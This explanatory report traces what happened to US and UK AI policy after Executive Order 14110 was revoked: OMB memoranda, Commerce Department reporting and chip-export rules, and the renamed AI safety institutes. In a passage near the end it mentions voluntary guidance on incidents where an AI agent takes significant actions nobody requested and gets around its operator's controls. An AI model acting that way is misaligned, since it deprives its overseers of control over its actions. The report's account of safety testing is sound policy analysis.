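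NIST had issued both documents under its own powers, so they outlasted the order, and the Action Plan called for the risk framework to be revised, not withdrawn. But federal agencies now have less reason to consult the framework. Young had recommended it to them as a source of further safeguards, but the corresponding passage of M-25-21 refers only to two of Trump's orders. Companies can keep using the guidance whatever the White House thinks of it, though NIST can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

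Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 covered military and intelligence systems, which the OMB memoranda exclude. He had called for it in Order 14110 but issued it as a separate directive, so revoking the order did not cancel it. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive from Trump that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and instructs agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Where the two directives conflict, agencies must follow the newer one, whether or not Trump formally cancelled the older one. Biden's memorandum outlived his order by at least sixteen months, but it is no longer a reliable guide to policy.

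### Two orders that Biden left in place

Trump signed two AI orders in his first term. Order 13859, of February 2019, promoted American AI research, data and training. Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), set principles for civilian agencies and required them to list their AI uses. Biden revoked dozens of Trump's orders in his first months in office but kept both of these. Both are among the six orders GAO reviewed for AI requirements on agencies.

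Unlike Order 14110, they survived a change of party, which shows that such a change does not by itself end an AI order. Biden probably kept them because he had little to gain from revoking them. They imposed no significant duties on companies, he had not campaigned against them, and their aims suited his own policy. Young made the chief AI officers responsible for carrying out part of Order 13960. Congress cannot be the main reason they survived, because Biden had already kept Order 13960 for nearly two years when the 2022 act told OMB to consider its principles.

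The comparison rests on only two orders, both much narrower than Biden's, but it fits what happened after 2025. The parts of Order 14110 that survived best were those closest to Order 13960, which Trump could continue as his own policy. The requirement that AI developers report to the government had no such precedent.

Agencies can carry out an order poorly even while it remains in force. GAO found that some of the agency inventories Order 13960 required for fiscal year 2022 were incomplete. Most of the listed uses were only planned, and about 200 were in operation.

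| Strand | Legal basis | Fate | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB policy on agencies' AI use | 2020 act and Order 14110 | M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 and kept most of its structure | Congress required a memorandum; Order 14179 set the timing |
| Chief AI officers | Order 14110 and OMB memoranda | Kept, with more emphasis on adoption | Useful to an administration that wanted more AI in government |
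| Use inventories | Order 13960 and 2022 act | Kept, with shorter reporting for common uses | Statute |
| Minimum safeguards | OMB memoranda | Kept in part, with a deadline 16 months later | Overlap with Trump's 2020 order |
| Rules for buying AI | 2022 act and OMB memoranda | M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 and kept most of its principles | Statute and shared aims |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Order 14110, through conditions on research funding | Sent for revision in May 2025; officials missed the August deadline | Both presidents wanted screening, but delay carried no penalty |
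| NIST guidance | NIST's own statutory powers | Outlasted the order as voluntary guidance | Did not depend on the order |
| National security memorandum | President's own authority | Survived the revocation; a June 2026 directive prevails where they conflict | Separate document, then new priorities |
| Orders 13859 and 13960 | Presidential orders | Biden kept both | Compatible aims and little to gain from repeal |

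## Two Commerce Department rules: one never finished, one never enforced

The Biden administration tried twice to place binding duties on the AI industry through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls and industry surveys. In September 2024 BIS proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter, but Biden left office before BIS finished the rule. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights. That rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

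### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of Order 14110 contained the order's most direct duties on AI developers. In it, Biden told the Commerce Department to require information from every company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed an intention to develop one. BIS listed the subjects in its later proposal, in the Federal Register (2024):

- training that is under way or planned, and how the company protects it against sophisticated attackers
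- who owns and holds the model weights, and how the company protects them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company did in response
- anything else that bears on the models' safety and reliability or on national security

Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models themselves.

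Biden also set thresholds for these duties. A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, a figure that state lawmakers later borrowed. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, presumably because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen. A cluster was covered if its theoretical top speed exceeded 10^20 operations a second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

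The cluster threshold could show the government who was able to train a reportable model before training began. Running at full speed, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second performs 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Developers never reach a cluster's full theoretical speed, and at 40% of it the same training run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

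The cluster threshold was less well matched to the threshold for biological models. The same cluster would reach 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes at full speed, and a cluster one thousandth of the size, with about 100 H100s, could do it in 11.6 days. Cluster reports would therefore have given the government little information about who could train a reportable biological model.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

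Under the Defense Production Act, the president can collect this kind of information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". In 2012, President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department through Executive Order 13603, and the department passed it on to BIS.

BIS used the power on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed his order, to send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. A survey does not require rulemaking, so BIS could act quickly, but the responses cover only one point in time. Biden had asked for information on an ongoing basis, and on 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would permanently require companies to provide it.

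Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the company's plans ended, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. BIS intended to cover biological models in a separate survey. The proposal did not give BIS the power to delay or stop a training run.

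BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split equally among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This is a small burden for a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run. But the estimate came from the agency that wanted the rule, and BIS reserved the right to ask about subjects beyond those it listed.

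Keeping the information secret was a more serious difficulty. BIS described it as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A single government office would have held details of how every leading American developer protected its model weights, which foreign spies would want. The law already required BIS to keep the answers confidential, but that would not prevent outsiders from stealing them.

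### Why BIS ran out of time

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024. Trump won the election less than four weeks later and took office 101 days after the comment period closed. BIS might have rushed out a short rule in that time, but Republicans controlled both houses of the incoming Congress, which could use the Congressional Review Act to overturn rules completed since about August 2024. To avoid that risk, BIS would have had to complete the final rule about a month before it published the draft.

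Most of the delay came before the proposal. BIS took 317 days after the order was signed to publish a draft of about six pages, much of which repeated the order's wording. The survey may have made a rule seem less urgent, since BIS already had a first set of answers.

It is unclear whether BIS ever formally withdrew the draft. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted, but this is weak evidence because the archive collected its copy in November 2024. A formal withdrawal would have changed little.

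It is also unclear whether companies stopped reporting. The proposal never created a duty to report quarterly, but BIS could have sent companies further surveys. The answers are confidential, so outsiders might not have heard about the surveys. Given Trump's instructions in Order 14179, BIS probably did not send any as a continuation of Biden's programme.

### Whether BIS needed the order

BIS could probably have surveyed AI developers without Order 14110. Its power to collect information came from the Defense Production Act, delegated through Order 13603, which Trump did not revoke. The White House budget office had also already approved surveys of this general kind, which BIS conducts across many industries. The proposal cited both orders as authority, so BIS would have had to remove the citation to Order 14110 and give its own reasons for the thresholds.

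A permanent rule would have been easier to challenge. The act refers to "industry studies", and an indefinite series of quarterly reports on safety tests looks more like regulation of AI than a study of the defence industry. BIS anticipated this objection, arguing that the armed forces cannot use models that behave unpredictably or that an enemy can sabotage, and that the defence industry must prepare for adversaries who misuse such models. The argument is strong for test results on reliability and cybersecurity, but weaker for some of the others BIS wanted, such as whether a model can copy itself. But the act lets the president collect whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", so a court would be reluctant to object.

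The legal question did not decide the outcome, because BIS answers to the president and had no reason to continue a programme he had just condemned. The statute is more useful to a later president who wants the reports back. BIS issued its first survey in under three months and could do so again without waiting for Congress or a new rule.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, rested on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so revoking Order 14110 did not affect it. The rule was meant to manage the global spread, or "diffusion", of advanced AI technology by controlling chips and model weights.

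Before 2025 the United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to China and to companies with headquarters there. The Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world and then made exceptions by country, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. It divided countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain and Japan, could import chips almost without limit.
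- Most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could receive.
- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not get the chips.

Buyers in the middle tier had two main ways to avoid waiting for an individual licence. A small buyer could use an exception covering about 1,700 advanced chips a year. A data centre operator could apply for "validated end user" status, which came with security and reporting conditions and, for some, a limit for each country.

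The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had published them. BIS identified these models using an adjustable threshold of training computation. Companies from the 18 allied countries could receive the weights under an exception, but had to store them in facilities that met security guidelines. Cloud providers had to watch for foreign customers who might train such a model on the providers' chips and then take the weights abroad.

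### The case against the rule

American companies and allied governments objected strongly, arguing that the rule could weaken American competitiveness and undermine AI innovation, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). A country that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones, and it may not switch back once its engineers have built their software around them. In that case, the rule would have cost American companies sales and helped China, the competitor it was meant to hold back.

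The argument depends on how many good chips China can make and export. In January 2025 the number was small enough that the danger seemed distant, but a permanent system also has to work in later years. BIS took a different approach when it later dropped the Diffusion Rule, warning companies everywhere that using certain Huawei AI chips risked breaking US export law.

The tiers were also a diplomatic problem. BIS placed Poland and Portugal in the middle tier, although both belong to NATO and the European Union. This implied that Washington trusted the two allies less than their neighbours, and it made it harder for a company to plan data centres across Europe.

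The rule addressed a real gap. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could rent them in a data centre abroad or buy them from a middleman. A worldwide licence requirement would have given BIS information about where large numbers of chips were going. Critics could accept this and still prefer narrower controls on the riskiest countries and customers, which is closer to what the Trump administration eventually adopted.

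### Why BIS did not have to ask for comments first

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. It could do this because section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export rules from the usual notice of proposed rulemaking. BIS also cites this exemption in a 2026 rule. Skipping the notice is practical because if BIS announced a draft chip control and then spent six months reading comments, foreign buyers would use that time to stockpile chips.

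The exemption also covers judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the kind of review that stopped a hasty repeal of the airbag rule. A company can still claim that an export rule violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, but it cannot make the usual claim that BIS failed to give good reasons. BIS can therefore remove export controls as quickly as it can impose them, and it can do both quickly.

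Biden's officials did not have to propose the rule first, so they were able to put it into effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration. But they gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some security conditions, and both dates fell in Trump's term.

### Two days before the deadline

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and publish a replacement. BIS argued in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule until BIS formally repealed it.

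A press release cannot repeal a regulation, but BIS could have lawfully suspended the Diffusion Rule by publishing a short notice. The exemption from rulemaking meant that it did not need public comments. According to the Federal Register, BIS used this method six months later, in November 2025, to suspend for one year an export rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies. That rule was less than two months old, and BIS suspended it during trade talks with China. BIS may have held back with the Diffusion Rule because it wanted to keep some provisions and had not yet decided which.

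Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to look into the announcement. In May 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) addressed whether the Congressional Review Act required BIS to submit the announcement to Congress, as it would a rule. The law firm Pillsbury read the decision as distinguishing ordinary enforcement discretion from a blanket policy that effectively suspends a regulation. The firm advised clients that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that companies would have to judge for themselves how much risk to take.

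That advice was correct, but GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule, and Trump could have vetoed any resolution Congress passed against the non-enforcement policy. BIS did not change course, and it acknowledged in a later regulation that the rule "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

The rule would have been harder to abandon if BIS had published it earlier. BIS allowed about 120 days between publication and compliance, so if it had published the rule by 22 September 2024, compliance would have begun before Trump took office. By May 2025 exporters would have had licences, and some data centre operators would have spent money to qualify for approval. They might have wanted to keep a system that gave them an advantage over competitors. But BIS could still have repealed the rule in a day, since the law would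 not have required it to take comments or weigh those investments.

The older controls on chips for China lasted longer, which partly supports the point about timing. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a 2023 licence requirement still applied to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries, wherever they operated. It had to issue that guidance because the informal abandonment of the Diffusion Rule had created doubt, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Companies had been complying with the requirement for over a year before Trump took office, but his administration also agreed with its purpose, and it changed the policy where it disagreed. In January 2026 it began to consider some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

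### A replacement that BIS withdrew

BIS sent the White House a draft replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", for review on 26 February 2026. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. The conditions depended on the size of the order. The lowest tier covered up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. For up to 100,000 chips, a foreign company would have needed assurances from its government. For 200,000 or more, the draft included a possible requirement that the foreign country invest in American data centres or give security guarantees, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

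The Commerce Department insisted that it would not return to Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", but people familiar with the new draft told Freifeld (2026) that the draft seemed quite burdensome too. The main difference was that Biden's framework sorted buyers by country, while the draft sorted them largely by the number of chips and what their governments offered in return. Commerce said it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States.

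BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, after fifteen days, without giving a reason. A former official thought the administration was divided over how to combine global sales of American AI with national security. The withdrawal did not change the law, because BIS had never published the draft. It left the Diffusion Rule in the regulations with nothing to replace it.

Meanwhile, the trade in rented computing power grew as data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia bought large numbers of advanced chips and rented time on them to Chinese companies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies could reasonably have believed this was legal because BIS had said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS now maintains that a separate 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements, including those where a Chinese company used more than half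 of a data centre's computing power, and says that companies that broke that rule should report themselves.

### The formal repeal

BIS finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a regulation about remote access to AI chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the regulation as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned days earlier amid allegations about a Chinese spy linked to one of Nvidia's customers.

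Two law firm alerts, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), describe what BIS removed and what it kept.

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | After 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips | Replaced by narrower controls |
| Exception for the 18 allies | Removed |
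| Exception for small orders | Removed |
| Approval scheme for data centres | Removed |
| Control on exporting model weights | Removed |
| Exception for chip manufacturing | Kept |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, wherever they go | Kept |

Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will give companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 758 H100 chips provide. That threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and for many shipments to the United Arab Emirates. The Trump administration thus adopted chip controls stricter than some of those it had called burdensome.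 But the new controls do not restrict the export of a finished model, so the removal of the control on model weights is a loss for anyone worried about the spread of dangerous models.

A later administration could repeal the new regulation as quickly as the one it replaced, because BIS again issued it as an interim final rule, with comments due by 19 January 2027. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the rule and that Treasury had helped write it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over issuing it. It also questions whether the 2018 act lets BIS control access to computing power, as opposed to shipments of chips. BIS had advised that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give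 it authority over remote access.

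## The British and American AI safety institutes change names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models and study their risks. Neither government asked its legislature to create the institute by statute, so ministers or officials could rename, redirect or close it on their own authority. Three years later both were still operating, though the British institute had changed its name once and the American one twice.

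A new name can come with a different mission or a loss of capacity. The British institute gave up some work on social harms but remained well funded. The American institute was damaged less by its renamings than by its small budget, a quick succession of directors, and an instruction from White House officials to stop publishing test results.

### Britain: a new name from the government already in office

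Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) around the time of the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute grew out of a taskforce to which the government had committed £100 million earlier that year. Its job was to test advanced models before and after release, do research on AI safety, and share what it learned with policymakers and other governments. It was to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI.

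Labour won the general election in July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government published the change the same day in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Labour had been in office for seven months by then, so the renaming did not result from a change of government.

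| Subject | Remit at the 2023 launch | Remit from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Included | Included, with more emphasis |
| Loss of human control over AI | Included | Included |
| Bias | Included | Left to other parts of the department |
| Freedom of speech | Not a stated priority | Ruled out as a focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | No dedicated team | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |

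Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, to explain the change. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI safely. He had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

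Kyle said the new name was closer to what the public expected of such a body. The timing suggests a diplomatic motive as well, though ministers did not give one. Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and Trump's officials disliked talk of AI safety.

### Whether the British institute's work changed

Kyle claimed that the institute's work "won't change". Taken literally, this was wrong, because he added a team and dropped a subject in the same announcement. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made the more defensible claim that its focus had been on security from the start.

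Dropping the work on bias was a loss, though probably a small one. In its early work, UK AISI had examined whether chatbots gave different career advice to people of different sexes and social backgrounds. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that funded outside projects, could not easily replace a team of government testers who had early access to new models.

UK AISI continued its research on dangerous abilities and did not narrow its work to crime and espionage. Its May 2025 research agenda covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, crime, and AI systems that act on their own. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its December report on trends in frontier AI drew on tests of more than 30 models and included some work on social effects such as political persuasion and emotional dependence.

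The strongest evidence of continued testing comes from AI companies' safety documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. Transformer is a news site whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety research, so it may favour such institutes, but anyone can check its claim against the companies' documents.

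American reports describe the British budget only by comparison. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American body's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British figure. Transformer included a loan, which brings the American total to about $15 million, and put British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million a year. They do not show whether the budget rose or fell after February 2025, but they make it unlikely that the renaming was a first step towards closing the institute.

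Some critics feared weaker scrutiny instead. Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large technology companies. She welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence, but warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluation to be independent of industry partnerships.

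The government gave her a reason to worry in the press release that announced the renaming, where it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and said it hoped to make similar deals with other leading companies. Kyle's department was therefore seeking help from a company whose models its own institute tested. UK AISI has since found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's models, which suggests that it still looks for problems, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has held anything back.

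### The British law that has not arrived

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and did not name a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said the law would make companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

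In 2025 ministers put off the short bill they had planned and talked about a broader one that would also cover AI and copyright. By September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill on frontier models. Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons throughout, so opposition votes cannot explain the delay.

As a result, UK AISI still needs companies' consent to test their models before release, and a minister could close it or change its remit without a vote in Parliament. It has survived one change of government because Labour wanted to keep it.

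### From US AISI to CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST in the same week that Biden signed Order 14110. The order's text did not mention an institute, and the department relied on powers it already had, so US AISI outlasted the revocation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* nevertheless describes the institute as established under the order.

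In August 2024 US AISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Late that year it used this access to test OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. It ran the tests jointly with the British institute, and the two later published their findings.

On 3 June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although US AISI had no power to impose standards.

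Journalists disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a sharp departure from Biden's approach, whereas FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said CAISI's main role was "more or less the same". FedScoop was more accurate about CAISI's tasks, because it would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for national security risks, and help industry write voluntary standards.

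But Lutnick also gave the centre new priorities. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome to American companies. By March 2026 CAISI's chief of staff was presenting a slide deck (NIST, 2026) with five focus areas: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American AI, and protection of American AI from adversaries. None of the five mentioned AI escaping human control.

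In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By early November CAISI had been renamed again, to CAISSI, presumably because of that order. The second renaming seems to have changed almost nothing else, since the mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely matches the tasks Lutnick had announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

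| Name | Dates | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Commerce Department under Biden |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Commerce Department under Trump |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | From autumn 2026 | Trump administration |
| Center for AI Security and Innovation | Proposed in June 2026 | Sponsors of a House bill |

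### New testing agreements and a deleted announcement

CAISI widened its access to companies' models in May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in force, though the parties had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan.

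CAISI now had agreements with five leading developers, up from two under Biden, even though President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and his commerce secretary had dropped "safety" from the centre's name. The companies had reason to cooperate because government tests can reveal weaknesses before criminals find them, and some may have hoped that voluntary testing would prevent stricter rules.

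The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The department gave no explanation, but people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the announcement removed while they finished an executive order on AI and security. The removal did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI continued to test models, but companies and the public were left less certain about what the government had agreed to do.

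### What CAISI could publish

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's order of 2 June. That order gave security agencies a larger role in testing. CAISI could continue its work inside the government. The Hindustan Times also ran the article, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

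The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, some of whom saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials resented Cairncross because they thought Trump's order had given another group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's powers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried instead that an overzealous testing process under any agency would slow the release of new models.

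CAISI could have published its main conclusions and still withheld sensitive details. Keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model finds software flaws could help attackers, and a developer may need time to fix a weakness. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that public findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

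In November the Associated Press described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. That is too sweeping, because several documents came out after the June instruction:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June
- a joint assessment with UK AISI, in July, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI
- ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, published in October with two security agencies
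- draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which the centre opened for comment in November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)

Both model assessments concern Chinese systems, so the halt seems to have mattered most for American models, including those CAISI tests under its five agreements. If CAISI finds a serious problem in one of them, the public may learn of it only if the developer publishes the finding.

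CAISI also appears to have published less about Chinese models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to test whether these models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing these results, and asked for an explanation by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). If the reports are right, the administration dropped part of its own plan within about a year, with no election in between.

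The October guidance is voluntary and covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's controls. The centre and its partner agencies recommend that companies share the details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Also in the autumn, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think closer contact could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre was never legally independent, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. But having a technical agency between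 them and the White House gave the testers some distance from political decisions.

### Money, staff and directors

Congress gave the American institute $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its budget therefore stayed the same after the change of president, even as the number of company agreements rose from two to five and the models became more capable. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

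Transformer estimated in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. The American centre still had very strong specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that such people could join the government for limited "tours of duty" and that this would require more money.

CAISI has had more trouble keeping directors. Elizabeth Kelly, who had led US AISI under Biden, left in February 2025. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting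 head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

The turnover of directors may have weakened the centre in ways its budget does not show. Companies give a testing body access to valuable, unreleased models partly because they trust the people who run it. Each new director has to rebuild that trust, and a specialist deciding whether to leave a well-paid job for the centre will notice how quickly the last two directors left.

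Transformer also found that CAISI had little influence on the government's most important decisions about models in mid-2026. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department restricted access, but senior White House and Treasury officials seem to have influenced the decision more than its results did. UK AISI cannot block a release either, but it has the advantage of working closely with Britain's cyber security agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Those links help its findings reach people in government, although a later prime minister could choose another adviser.

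The companies' safety documents that credited UK AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities did not credit CAISI with any. Part of the reason may be that CAISI gave developers findings that they did not publish. But CAISI probably also found less, because it had a much smaller staff and budget.

### The network of institutes loses the word "safety" too

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to connect their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Biden's officials hosted the meeting two weeks after Trump won the election.

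The network survived, and by the end of 2025 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits a group whose members mainly compare methods for testing models. It also drops the word "safety", which the American government no longer used for its own institute. NIST has since announced the network's list of key practices and open questions on measurement, so the United States did not abandon the network.

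Cooperation between individual members may be more useful than the network itself. The British and American institutes have a separate agreement to share research and testing. Their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They did this work after both had changed their names and within weeks of the White House's publishing restrictions.

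The instruction for CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation could make wider cooperation harder. The AI Office, which represents the European Union in the network, enforces the kind of law American officials object to. The members can still agree on how to measure a model's abilities, but they may disagree about what a government should do with the result.

### Bills to put the American centre into law

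A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to set up a new agency. Kratsios agreed that writing CAISI into law was an important part of Trump's AI agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Five months later, officials from the same administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. An administration can evidently want a permanent testing body and also want tight control over it.

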